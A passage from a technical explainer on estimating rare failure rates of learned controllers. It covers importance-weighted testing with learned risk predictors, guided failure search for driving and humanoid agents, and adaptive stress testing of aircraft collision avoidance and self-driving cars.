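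Suppose the predictor in the example still gives ordinary starts a failure probability of one in a million, but they really fail once in 10,000 episodes. Half of all failures now come from ordinary starts, and p about doubles. With a = 1/2, the second moment is the same as in random testing, so the predictor no longer helps. With a = 1, it is 50 times larger than in random testing. With a = 1/4, it is 40% smaller, which is the best any proposal can do here. A smaller exponent also means the tester could discover the mistake sooner. A failure from an ordinary start turns up about once in 20,000 episodes with a = 1/2, but only about once in a million with a = 1.

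Uesato and colleagues suggest that a larger exponent may work better if f overestimates the risk, and a smaller one if f underestimates it. But a constant factor in f cancels from the proposal, so the exponent can help only when the predictor's errors differ between safe and dangerous starts.

A simple case makes this precise. If f is proportional to f\*^b for some power b, then f^a is proportional to √f\* when

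$$a = \frac{1}{2b}.$$

In the example with the underrated starts, the true risks differ by a factor of 100 and the predicted risks by a factor of 10,000. The predictor therefore exaggerates the contrast with b = 2, and the best exponent a is 1/4. A predictor that overrates the safest starts flattens the contrast instead, so the best exponent is above 1/2. The risk scores of He and colleagues flatten it mildly, shrinking a hundredfold difference in risk to about fiftyfold. An exponent of about 0.59 would restore the square-root rule between two such starts.

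Moderate errors do little harm at a = 1/2. Suppose that f, apart from a constant factor, is nowhere more than r times too high or r times too low. Kantorovich's inequality, which bounds the product of the average of a quantity and the average of its reciprocal, then shows that the second moment is at most

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(r + 2 + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

times the smallest possible value. For threefold errors in both directions this factor is 1.33, and for tenfold errors it is about 3. A tester who has no information about the predictor's errors could thus reasonably keep a = 1/2. The guarantee becomes weak if f misses a whole kind of failure, since r may then be in the thousands. One protection is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the test cases from P itself and so limits the weights.

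After observing some failures of the tested agent, a tester can also estimate the best exponent. The average of w·c·f^(−a) over a first batch of guided tests estimates E[f\*f^(−a)], and the same batch can be used for every value of a. Multiplying this average by the average of f^a over many draws from P gives an estimate of the second moment, and the tester can choose the a that minimises it. However, a kind of failure that did not occur in the first batch does not affect this choice, so the tester may choose too high an exponent when a low one is most needed.

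Chen and Choe go further and refit the predictor itself. They use the first m of n runs as a pilot, fit a model to its squared outcomes, draw the remaining cases from the estimated square-root rule and combine both sets of runs. If the model has the right form and only its parameters are unknown, m should grow in proportion to n^(2/3), so eight times as many runs call for a pilot only four times as large. The humanoid falls too rarely for such a pilot, so the records of weaker agents are used instead.

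### Drawing the test cases

The tester now needs a way to draw from q, although neither q nor its normalising constant A = E[f^a] is known exactly. Uesato and colleagues use rejection sampling, which needs only draws from P and values of f:

1. Draw an initial condition X from P.
2. Compute f(X) and keep X with probability f(X)^a. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.
3. Run the agent once from X. Record 1/f(X)^a if it fails and 0 if it doesn't.
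4. After n episodes, average the records and multiply the result by an estimate of A, the average of f^a over m new draws from P.

The probability density of drawing x and then keeping it is P(x)f(x)^a, and the overall chance of keeping a draw is A. The kept cases therefore have density q(x) = P(x)f(x)^a/A, so the importance weight P(x)/q(x) is A/f(x)^a. Step 3 divides by f(x)^a, and step 4 supplies the factor A.

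An estimated constant might seem to undermine the claim that the method is unbiased, but it does not. Write Â for the estimate of A, and R for the average of the records. The average of Â over many repetitions is A, and the average of R is p/A. Since the tester computes Â from separate draws, the two are independent, and the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A\,R] = \mathbb{E}[\hat A]\;\mathbb{E}[R] = A\cdot\frac{p}{A} = p.$$

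The argument depends on both details of step 4. If the tester reused the draws from step 1 to estimate A, the two factors would no longer be independent, and the estimate could have a small bias. Dividing by an estimated constant could also introduce a small bias, because the average of 1/Â is not 1/A.

Estimating A adds some variance, but reducing it takes little compute because it needs no episodes. In the two-region example with an exact predictor and a = 1/2, a million draws determine A to within about 0.5%. The relative error from 10,000 test episodes is about 20%, so the error in A hardly matters.

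Rejection sampling discards most of the initial conditions it draws. In the example, A is 0.00199, so the tester draws about 500 for each one tested. The proportional rule would need about 9,900. The exponents 1/4 and 3/4 give estimates with the same variance, but 3/4 needs a hundred times as many draws, which is another reason to prefer the lower exponent when two give the same variance.

A tester who knows an upper limit for f can avoid many of these draws. No start in the example has a risk above 0.01, so the tester can keep X with probability (f(X)/0.01)^a. This leaves q unchanged because the constant cancels, and with a = 1/2 it reduces the draws per test from about 500 to about 50. The tester must then use the same version of f, rescaled or original, in both steps 3 and 4.

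For the humanoid, even 500 draws per test would add only about a fifth to the time an episode takes. The running times that Uesato and colleagues report imply that one episode takes about 2.5 seconds and that a computer can draw at least 900 poses per second and predict their risk, so 500 draws would take about half a second. On a physical robot, the difference in time between drawing poses and running an episode would usually be larger still, since nobody has to put the robot into the poses that the sampler rejects.

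The calculation changes if each draw from P takes substantial compute. Ko and Byon assume, as Uesato and colleagues do, that a draw takes almost no compute compared with running the simulator. In the example, if a draw took about 5% as much compute as an episode, the 500 draws per test would cancel the 26-fold gain. With the upper limit on f, the gain would disappear only when a draw took about as much compute as an episode.

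Draws take a lot of work to collect when initial conditions have to come from the real world. A car company might define P by the traffic situations its cars meet, and would then have to drive more to collect more of them. At 500 draws per test, a log of 10,000 situations would supply only about 20 test cases. The humanoid's pool of poses also took many recorded runs to build, but it was built only once and then served as P for every later test.

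A tester with a fixed pool doesn't need rejection sampling. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a method for choosing which test inputs to label. It scores every input in the pool and draws each one with probability equal to its score divided by the sum of all scores. In failure testing, the score would be f^a. The tester computes it once for every member of the pool, so A is known exactly and no draw is rejected. However, the estimate is of the failure rate on the pool, which can differ from the rate in operation if the pool contains few dangerous situations.

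If the initial conditions are too complex for a predictor to rank individually, the tester can sort them into a few broad groups, as *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests for choosing evaluation inputs in general. Let group k have probability Pₖ under ordinary conditions and average failure probability f̄ₖ. If the tester draws from P within each group, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies to the groups in place of single starts, and the best share of tests for group k is

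$$q_k = \frac{P_k\sqrt{\bar f_k}}{\sum_j P_j\sqrt{\bar f_j}}.$$

The two-region example applies this formula to two groups. The tester needs only one rough failure rate per group, which is much easier to learn from scarce failures than a risk for every pose. However, the tester can't exploit differences within a group. If all of a group's failures come from a thousandth of its members, the formula still spreads that group's tests over the whole group.

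## Measured savings in finding failures and estimating their rate

How much testing these rules save depends on how good the learned predictor is, so the savings can only be determined by experiment. Uesato and colleagues measured them in 2018 on their driving agents and humanoids. Both simulators were fast enough to check the results against millions of random tests.

The driving agent steers a car alone on a track in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. A generator builds each track from random waypoints and rejects any track that crosses itself. Twelve numbers describe each track by giving the positions and curvatures of its waypoints. At each step the agent receives 15 numbers about its position, its velocity and the nearby track, and earns a reward proportional to its speed along the centre line. Hitting a wall counts as the failure, brings a large penalty and ends the episode. An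 episode lasts at most 3,600 steps. Training one agent took about 270,000 episodes, or four hours on 100 processors and a graphics card.

The humanoid stands in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its policy receives 67 numbers describing joint angles, velocities and positions, and the reward grows with the height of its head. Training took eight hours on 32 processors and a graphics card.

The method is meant for rare failures, so the researchers made both kinds of agent more reliable than standard training would have. They trained the drivers on sharper turns. During testing, the drivers always took the most probable action, which roughly halved their crash rate. The researchers trained the humanoids partly on 1,000 recorded runs of another agent, which cut their rate of falls to about a quarter. The search experiments used five agents of each kind.

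### Finding one failure

If the tester knew f\* exactly, the quickest way to see a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the riskiest initial condition. Let M be the largest value of f\*. No episode can fail with a probability above M, so the average wait for a failure is at least 1/M episodes, and repeating the riskiest initial condition achieves this minimum.

With a learned predictor this plan is fragile. The highest point of f may be hard to find, and if f is wrong there, the tester could repeat a harmless start forever. Uesato and colleagues therefore use a simpler search that keeps changing the start:

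1. Draw n initial conditions from P.
2. Compute f for each and pick the one with the highest value.
3. Run the agent once from it. Stop if the agent fails, and otherwise return to step 1.

They set n to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid without tuning it, because a tester looking for a first failure has none to tune on. They then repeated the experiment with n ten times smaller and ten times larger. The table gives the expected number of episodes until the first failure, as the median over five agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

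| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replay of training failures | found none | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Guided search, n ten times smaller | 23 (4–61) | 173 (57–220) |
| Guided search, original n | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Guided search, n ten times larger | 3 (2–6) | 11 (7–25) |

Uesato and colleagues also calculated the saving for each agent separately. With the original n, the median saving was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid, and the lowest values were 65-fold and 2,100-fold. They measured failure frequencies over 20,000 guided and 5 million random episodes per agent, so the savings don't depend on the luck of a single search. For the median humanoid, though, the 5 million random episodes contain only about 45 falls, so the estimate of 110,000 random episodes per fall has an uncertainty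 of about 15%.

Replaying old failures needs no predictor, but for the median humanoid it was about 300 times slower than guided search. Replay can also find no failures at all, because an agent may learn during training to handle the starts from which it once failed but still fail from others. One humanoid's old failures never recurred, so the tester had to replay all of them before turning to random testing. The 220,000 episodes in the table are more than random testing needed for any of the five agents. In driving, no agent crashed again on the few training tracks that could occur under P, so the tester switched to random testing almost at once.

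The results for different n also show how well the predictor ranks poses, although Uesato and colleagues don't use them for this. Take one of the n candidate poses. The chance that it would end in a fall if the tester ran it is p. Write Sₙ for the chance that the predictor ranks such a pose above the other n − 1 candidates. Only one candidate can come first, so the chances add up over all n of them:

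$$P(\text{fall}) = n\,p\,S_n, \qquad \text{saving} = \frac{P(\text{fall})}{p} = n\,S_n.$$

The saving can therefore never exceed n. For the humanoid, a 3,100-fold saving with n = 10,000 means that Sₙ is 31%. Sₙ is roughly two thirds with n = 1,000 and a tenth or less with n = 100,000. About two thirds of the falls in ordinary operation would thus start from poses that the predictor ranks above 999 random others, which is very good for a predictor whose training records contained almost no falls of the finished agent. The other third start from poses that look less unusual, and a search with n = 10,000 hardly ever tests them.

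A larger n always reduced the number of episodes needed to find a fall, but it didn't always save time. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall, at 2.5 seconds per episode. Guided search with n = 10,000 took 6 minutes for 33 episodes, or about 11 seconds each, and most of that time went to drawing and scoring poses. At these speeds, a search would take about 10 minutes with n = 1,000 and about 16 minutes with n = 100,000, even though the larger search needs only 11 episodes. On a physical robot, where an episode takes minutes and a person has to supervise it, n = 100,000 would probably be the best of the three.

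These times exclude predictor training. For driving, random testing took 2.7 hours to find a crash and guided search took 1.1 minutes. Including the 5 minutes of predictor training reduces the gain to 27-fold. For the humanoid, including 70 minutes of training reduces it to 61-fold. (An appendix gives 50 minutes, which would make the gain about 80-fold.) The tester trains the predictor only once, so the gain grows with each additional failure found. Finding ten humanoid falls would take about 32 days with random testing and a little over two hours with guided search, including training.

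### Estimating the failure rate

To measure the accuracy of the rate estimates, Uesato and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation many times at each budget and counted how often the estimate fell outside the interval from p/3 to 3p, where p is the failure rate measured in separate random tests. Those tests were the 20 million episodes already mentioned for the humanoid and 5 million for driving. For driving, two standard errors were at most 5% of the estimate of p.

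In driving, the weighted estimate was within a factor of 3 of the true failure rate 95% of the time after 750 episodes. Random testing needed 11,000 episodes to do the same, so the saving was 14-fold. For the humanoid, the weighted estimate needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, a 34-fold saving. At 2.5 seconds per episode, that is about 10 hours of simulation instead of 15 days. Guided testing was also clearly ahead with a target of a factor of 2 or 5, so the choice of 3 doesn't explain the result.

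The 34-fold saving in estimation is large, but about ninety times smaller than the saving in search. For the humanoid, getting a usable estimate with random testing takes about five times as long as finding a first fall, because the estimate requires 4.75 expected falls instead of one. With guided testing, it takes about 450 times as long. A search can succeed by repeatedly testing the same few dangerous poses, while an estimate must also account for falls that start elsewhere. The tester must therefore spend many episodes on poses with moderate or low predicted risk, which rarely produce a fall.

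Even a perfect predictor would leave a gap. Since f\* is at most M everywhere, √f\* is at least f\*/√M. Averaging over P gives E[√f\*] ≥ p/√M. Random testing has a second moment of p and the square-root rule has (E[√f\*])², so their ratio satisfies

$$\frac{p}{(\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{f^*}])^2} \le \frac{M}{p}.$$

The right-hand side is the saving of the perfect searcher, which needs 1/M episodes where random testing needs 1/p. When M is well below 1, the second moment nearly equals the variance, so the estimate can hardly ever gain more than the search does. The two gains are equal only if every start that can fail does so with probability M.

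In the earlier two-region example, where 1% of starts fail once in 100 episodes and the rest once in a million, a perfect searcher needs 100 episodes per failure instead of 9,900. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, the square-root rule needs 950 episodes instead of 47,000. The savings are 99-fold for finding failures and about 50-fold for estimating their rate, a much smaller gap than the humanoid's. The humanoid's gap may be larger because its falls are spread over poses with widely varying risks, because the predictor misjudges many of those poses, or both. The published results don't separate these two possible causes.

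The driving comparison needs a small correction because the 14-fold saving in estimation and the 198-fold saving in search probably don't describe the same agent. If random testing needs 4.75 expected crashes to reach the target, a budget of 11,000 episodes implies an agent that crashes about once in 2,300 episodes, which is more reliable than the median driver in the search experiment.

Uesato and colleagues take the results as evidence that the proposal covers all kinds of failure. They argue that if it had badly undersampled some kinds, the large weights of those failures would have made the estimate far too variable. This argument rules out only large gaps, because an estimate that misses 40% of the falls still passes the test for a factor of 3, and even the test for a factor of 2.

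### Choosing the most reliable checkpoint

A developer who has saved many versions of an agent may care less about any version's exact failure rate than about which version fails least. Uesato and colleagues took 50 checkpoints from the training of a humanoid, evenly spaced after the unreliable early phase, and divided up to 500,000 test episodes equally among them. After 10,000 random episodes each, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, and the tester could only choose among those 36 at random. This result is roughly as expected, since a checkpoint that falls once in 30,000 episodes has a 72% chance of completing 10,000 without a fall.

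With the same number of episodes, guided testing made the weaker checkpoints fall early on and selected a checkpoint over three times as reliable as random testing's choice. In a workshop version of the paper, Uesato and colleagues report medians over five repetitions. Random testing selected a checkpoint that fell about once in 30,000 episodes, and guided testing selected one that fell about once in 100,000. All five guided choices were more reliable than any of the five random ones. The last checkpoint, which many developers would simply have deployed, fell once in 50,000 episodes.

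Average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, so a developer who watches only the reward would not notice that reliability goes up and down. Giving the predictor the agent's training progress as an input allows one fitted predictor to be used for all 50 tested versions of the agent.

The researchers judged the choices against 160,000 random episodes per checkpoint, 8 million in total, which took 231 processor-days. Even in a test this large, a checkpoint that falls once in 100,000 episodes should fall only once or twice. Two checkpoints never fell, and the researchers counted them as falling once in 160,000 episodes, which if anything understates the gain. The test can show that the guided choices were better as a group than the random ones, but it is too noisy to show which of the best checkpoints is the best.

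Uesato and colleagues used checkpoints selected this way in the humanoid search experiments, so the median rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes is for each agent's checkpoint with the lowest estimated failure rate, not its last checkpoint. They measured the rates again after the selection, which matters because the lowest estimate tends to be too low.

### Costs outside the episode counts

All these comparisons leave out the episodes that produced the training records. That is reasonable for a developer who has just trained the agent and kept the logs. An outside tester who receives only the finished policy has no records, and would have to train or obtain weaker agents and run them. The humanoid's predictor used 200,000 training episodes. If the tester had to run them, they would take up to 140 hours, nearly twice as long as random testing needs to find a first fall. Estimating the failure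 rate would then take 215,000 episodes in total, compared with 510,000 for random testing, so the saving would shrink from 34-fold to 2.4-fold. In driving there would be no saving, because the predictor used 150,000 episodes and the random test it replaces needs only 11,000.

Fast simulators have the opposite effect, making the speedup smaller than the reduction in episodes. The humanoid search used 3,100 times fewer episodes but was only about 770 times faster, excluding predictor training, because most of its time went into drawing and scoring poses. When episodes are slow or expensive, the speedup approaches the reduction in episodes. However, the tester must be able to start the agent from any chosen initial condition, which is much easier in a simulator than on a road.

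Uesato and colleagues ran 25 million random episodes to learn the true failure rates, which they needed to check the guided estimates. A tester using the method doesn't have to repeat this check, which amounts to about 580 days of simulator time for the humanoid alone. The check would be impractical for an agent that fails once in 100 million episodes, so the method's accuracy at such rates has to be inferred from tests on less reliable agents.

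To guard against a bad predictor, Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test of equal size alongside the guided one. If the random test finds several failures, the tester reports the random test's estimate. Otherwise, the tester reports the guided estimate. The method then never needs more than twice as many episodes as random testing, but if the random test finds no failures, the tester can't use it to check whether the guided estimate is correct.

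### Later rate estimates

More recently, He and colleagues used weighted testing in their work on retraining robot policies on risky situations, described earlier. For their simulated four-legged robot, they used their criticality model to choose bumps in the ground during each episode, and multiplied the weights of the individual choices to get the episode's weight. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000, and each estimate used about 120,000 episodes.

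Over six rounds of guided retraining, the estimated failure rates were 3.05, 2.80, 2.48, 2.62, 2.45 and 2.43 in 10,000. Changing the rule that decides when the retrained policy takes over then lowered the rate to 1.47 in 10,000. Three rounds of retraining on randomly collected data gave 3.57, 3.99 and 3.89 in 10,000.

A random test of the same size would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy, with a standard error of 0.55 in 10,000, which is larger than any change from one round of guided retraining to the next. Comparisons between rounds are therefore informative only if weighted testing was considerably more precise, and He and colleagues don't report how much more precise it was. The original policy failed in at least 681 of the guided episodes. If all these failures had the same weight, the relative error would be below 4%, compared with 15% for random testing. But the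 weights are products over many time steps and can differ widely, so the actual gain may be much smaller. He and colleagues write that testers have to calculate the gain from the observed weights and outcomes.

Their experiment on a physical robot arm allows a rough calculation. The arm had to put a banana on a plate. Each policy made 50 attempts from starting positions that the researchers drew using the risk scores, and they again weighted the results.

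| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval | Random attempts for an interval of equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.2% | 6.2–16.7% | about 140 |
| Retrained on random data | 18.1% | 9.4–28.3% | about 65 |
| Guided retraining, with the original policy as fallback | 3.7% | 1.3–6.6% | about 195 |

The last column uses the usual normal approximation for a proportion. It suggests that guided testing reduced the testing needed by a factor of 1.3 to 4, which would be valuable on a physical robot but is far from the 34-fold saving for the humanoid. Failure rates of a few percent leave less room for improvement. The intervals may also be too narrow, because He and colleagues calculated them by resampling the 50 recorded attempts, and a failure with a large weight that happened not to occur can't appear in any resample. Their effective sample size of 12.4 is a poor guide to the accuracy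 of the failure rates, because the formula they used ignores the outcomes.

The same predictor also selected the training cases and determined which policy acted. If it misses a kind of failure, both retraining and evaluation will miss it too. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues could compare their estimates with a reference rate from a very large random test. For the four-legged robot, He and colleagues publish no such check. At 3.6 failures per 10,000 episodes, a random test would need only about 280,000 episodes to reach 100 expected failures.

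The full method combines a failure predictor learned from weaker agents with a weighted estimate of the failure rate. The evidence that it gives correct rates comes mainly from the driving and humanoid experiments of the team that invented it, because no other group appears to have published a test of the 2018 rate estimates.

### Independent tests of the search

The search method has had more attention. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, applied it to two agents that brake a car in front of an obstacle 100 metres away. Only the car's initial speed varies in the simpler scenario. The other scenario adds a patch of road with different grip, and the patch's size and position also vary. They searched for 100 failures with each method.

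Random testing needed 10,738 episodes per failure on average in the simpler scenario and 22,252 in the other, both more than the agent's entire training. Guided search needed 6 and 36, savings of about 1,800-fold and 600-fold. The 1,800-fold saving is less impressive than it looks. If only the fastest cars crash, one crash in 10,738 episodes corresponds to speeds above roughly 79 miles per hour under the paper's speed distribution, and a predictor that had learned only that speed is dangerous would find the crashes immediately.

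Vardhan and Sztipanovits also report that the quality of the predictor varied widely between training runs, which they attribute to the uneven progress of the policies. If an agent gets worse and then recovers during training, its failures from that period may have little to do with its final weaknesses. Using smaller policy updates to make progress smoother helped only slightly. They give no figures for the variation, so it is unclear how often a tester would end up with a useless predictor.

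As a remedy, they fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the starts of known failures and drew new test cases from it. Sampling from the mixture alone took 4 episodes per failure in the harder scenario but 3,991 in the simpler one, where the recorded failures were apparently far from the finished agent's. When they alternated between the mixture and the predictor and updated the mixture with every new failure, finding a failure took 3 episodes in the simpler scenario and 5 in the harder one. This supports starting from the records of weaker agents and then learning from the finished agent's own failures.

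Biagiola and Tonella (2023) used the 2018 search as a baseline in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. They keep the predictor trained on the agent's training episodes but replace the random candidates with starts that their tool, Indago, changes step by step to raise the predicted risk. In a parking task, for example, it may turn the car to face away from its parking space. Indago can begin with random starts or recorded training failures, and it can use the predictor's gradient to choose which feature to change. On parking, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50% more failures than the 2018 search, and the failures were 78% more diverse by the paper's measure.

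This helps a developer who wants examples of failures to fix, but it doesn't help estimate the failure rate. The tester doesn't know how likely the tool was to arrive at a particular start, so they can't compute an importance weight. The starts also only have to be valid, even if they would rarely occur in ordinary operation. A follow-up, *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), adds variety among the starts as a second goal of the search, alongside predicted risk.

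*DreamTest* (2026) raises two objections to how researchers have counted failures in such comparisons. An outcome recorded during training may no longer hold for the finished agent, and a search that starts from recorded failures may find the same ones again. The recommended version of Indago starts from recorded failures, so its lead over the 2018 search could include some failures already recorded during training, though how many is unknown. The remedy is to rerun every start with the finished agent and count only new failures. The 2018 searches meet the first requirement because they ran the finished agent in every test, and with 60 million poses to draw from, the humanoid search would almost never have repeated a pose from training.

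## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely failure

The guided searches above choose how an episode starts and leave later events to chance. In many systems, though, the danger arises later. For example, a car approaching an empty crossing is safe until a pedestrian steps out or a sensor gives a wrong distance. Adaptive stress testing chooses such disturbances at each time step, using reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence that makes the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full and reports its use on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

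Lee and colleagues look for the most likely failure, because searching for any failure would often produce useless results. A tester can force almost any system to fail. For example, if another car swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment, no driver could avoid the collision. Finding the most likely failure requires a probability model of the disturbances, which experts can write down or developers can fit to data.

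### The search as a decision problem

Earlier, Z stood for all the randomness in an episode that the tester could not control. Here the tester does control it. Z splits into disturbances z₀, z₁ and so on, one per time step, and ρ(z | s) is the ordinary probability of disturbance z when the simulator is in state s. (For continuous disturbances such as accelerations, ρ is a probability density.) If F is the set of failure states and T the step at which the episode ends, the most likely failure path solves

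$$\max_{z_0,\dots,z_{T-1}} L = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\rho(z_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_T\in F.$$

As in Corso and Kochenderfer's transfer experiments, a reinforcement-learning adversary chooses the disturbances. The simulator, with the tested system inside it, is the adversary's environment. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t=\begin{cases} B & \text{if the episode has ended in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if it has ended without one,}\\ \log\rho(z_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

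B is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the episode came to a failure. For aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest approach. A tester without such a measure can replace −d with a large negative constant, but the adversary then gets no more reward for a near miss than for an uneventful flight, so it learns more slowly.

Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the rewards add up to log L + B for a failing path and log L − d for a safe one. All failing paths get the same B, so the one with the highest total is the most likely. A failing path also beats a safe one whenever

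$$B + d > \log\frac{L_{\text{safe}}}{L_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Suppose the most likely safe path has a probability of one in 100 and the most likely failing path one in 10¹⁸. The natural logarithm of their ratio is about 37. With B = 20, a likely near miss could score higher than any failure, but with B = 40 it could not. The adversary must also weight early and late rewards equally. Many reinforcement-learning programs discount later rewards, which here would reduce the penalty for unlikely disturbances late in the path.

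*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a more general reward with two optional hints. The first is a penalty at the end of safe episodes, such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian. Failing paths never incur it, so it can't change which of them ranks first. The second is added at every step, including on failing paths, so it can change their ranking.

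### Tree search over random seeds

Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. Their adversary therefore controls only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. Each seed fixes the disturbance at one step. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same path, so the adversary can use the list in place of the hidden state and return to an earlier situation by replaying its seeds from the start.

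The adversary uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. Each iteration simulates one episode:

1. At each situation already in the tree, add a new random seed if the number of seeds tried there is below kNᵃ, where N counts earlier visits and k and a are constants.
2. Choose the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average total reward after that seed, n is the number of times the adversary has tried it, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few tries.
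3. On reaching a new situation, add it to the tree and finish the episode with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the path if its total reward is the best so far.

With the published settings of k = 0.5 and a = 0.85, a search of 2,000 iterations tries about 320 different seeds for the first step, roughly six times each. A random seed produces each disturbance with its ordinary probability, so step 3 is random testing from that point on. The search improves on random testing by returning to promising beginnings. However, similar seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the adversary can't improve a path by changing a disturbance slightly.

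### Near-collisions between aircraft

Collision-avoidance systems warn pilots about nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tell them to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. Simulated pilots always followed the system's advice, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones, and the sensors had no noise.

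The two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model of radar data covering US airspace. For three-aircraft encounters, the researchers placed the planes on a circle, flying towards its centre. The starting encounter stayed fixed during each search.

| Search | Starting encounters | Iterations for each | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | from 18 starts |
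| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | from 25 starts |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28 paths from 10 starts |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39 paths from 22 starts |

The 18 successes in 100 searches do not mean that 18% of encounters end in a near-collision. In about six million simulated encounters from the same radar-based model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000. The starts of the other 82 searches are not necessarily safe, because the adversary may have missed a failure.

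Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random testing for equal amounts of computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions as its time increased. Random testing found none at any time limit, so tree search was clearly better, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one pattern, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In another, a pilot flying level suddenly manoeuvred towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider such behaviour extremely rare in practice. Earlier warnings might prevent some of these cases but would also cause more unnecessary alerts.

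The three-aircraft searches found a fault in the logic itself. The systems coordinate in pairs to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew about this problem, and the developers of both systems were working on it.

### Failures that a baseline avoids

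A developer replacing an old system wants to know where the new one is worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators on the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the baseline. The disturbances are identical until the two systems behave differently. Let cᵢ be 1 if system i fails and 0 if it doesn't, with 1 for the new system and 2 for the baseline. The total reward is then

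$$B(c_1-c_2)-d_1(1-c_1)+d_2(1-c_2)+\log L_1+\log L_2.$$

The adversary's reward is highest when the new system fails and the baseline stays far from failure. The baseline's miss distance d₂ still affects the reward after the new system has failed, so this formula does not quite select the most likely difference between the systems. If d₂ is in feet, one more foot of separation in the baseline simulation adds as much reward as making the two paths jointly 2.7 times as likely.

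ACAS X's later alerts caused some of the near-collisions that occurred only with that system. Alerting late reduces false alarms, but it leaves little time to respond when aircraft climb or descend quickly. TCAS sometimes instructed aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed the instruction too late.

Lee and colleagues note that the search found 39% more near-collision paths for TCAS than for ACAS X, which agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer. The search kept the ten best paths from each start, and these can be nearly identical, so the numbers of starts (22 and 10) are the fairer comparison. Neither ratio measures how much safer ACAS X is. Lee and colleagues cite the six million simulated encounters for that, in which the near-collision rate was 20% lower with ACAS X.

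### Learning to choose disturbances

A neural network can adjust disturbances gradually, which seeds do not allow. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) used deep reinforcement learning to train a network to control pedestrians at a crossing. At each step, the network chose each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car approached at 25 miles per hour and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. The researchers knew this made the car unsafe, but they used it because their aim was to test the search.

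Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios. Rewards closer to zero mean that the disturbances were closer to expected behaviour.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps per run | Tree search: reward | Network: steps | Network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the lane | 4.9 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 18,500 | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
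| Two pedestrians | 16 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues write that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. But they had multiplied the average number of steps per tree search by 100, to represent the runs needed for a reliable result. Without this factor, as in the table, the network needed 6 times fewer steps in the first scenario and 16 times fewer in the third, but 43 times more in the second. The step counts also measure different things, because the tree search counts stop at the first collision, while the network continued to improve its path.

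The network's better rewards are stronger evidence. Tree search was bad at reducing sensor errors to zero, and the small errors added up over the episode. Even with these errors removed from the score, tree search's rewards were −71, −15 and −104, all worse than the network's.

However, the reward in this study only approximates likelihood. Koren and colleagues replaced log ρ with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its expected value. Under their normal distribution, the log-likelihood falls by M²/2. For example, a path with three small jolts of M = 1 is e³, or about 20, times as likely as a path with one large jolt of M = 3, if everything else is as expected. But the small jolts reduce the reward by 2.08 and the large jolt by only 1.39, so the adversary would choose the less likely path.

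The failure that adaptive stress testing finds also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the car's path and was to blame for the collision, so neither scenario showed how to improve the car. Only the second revealed a flaw in the car, which ignored people on the kerb. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal definition of blame.

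This first network needed access to the simulator's state and had to be trained again for every starting situation. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) removed both requirements with a recurrent network, which remembers its earlier actions. They trained it on random starts from a continuous range of positions and speeds, then divided the range into 32 regions to compare methods.

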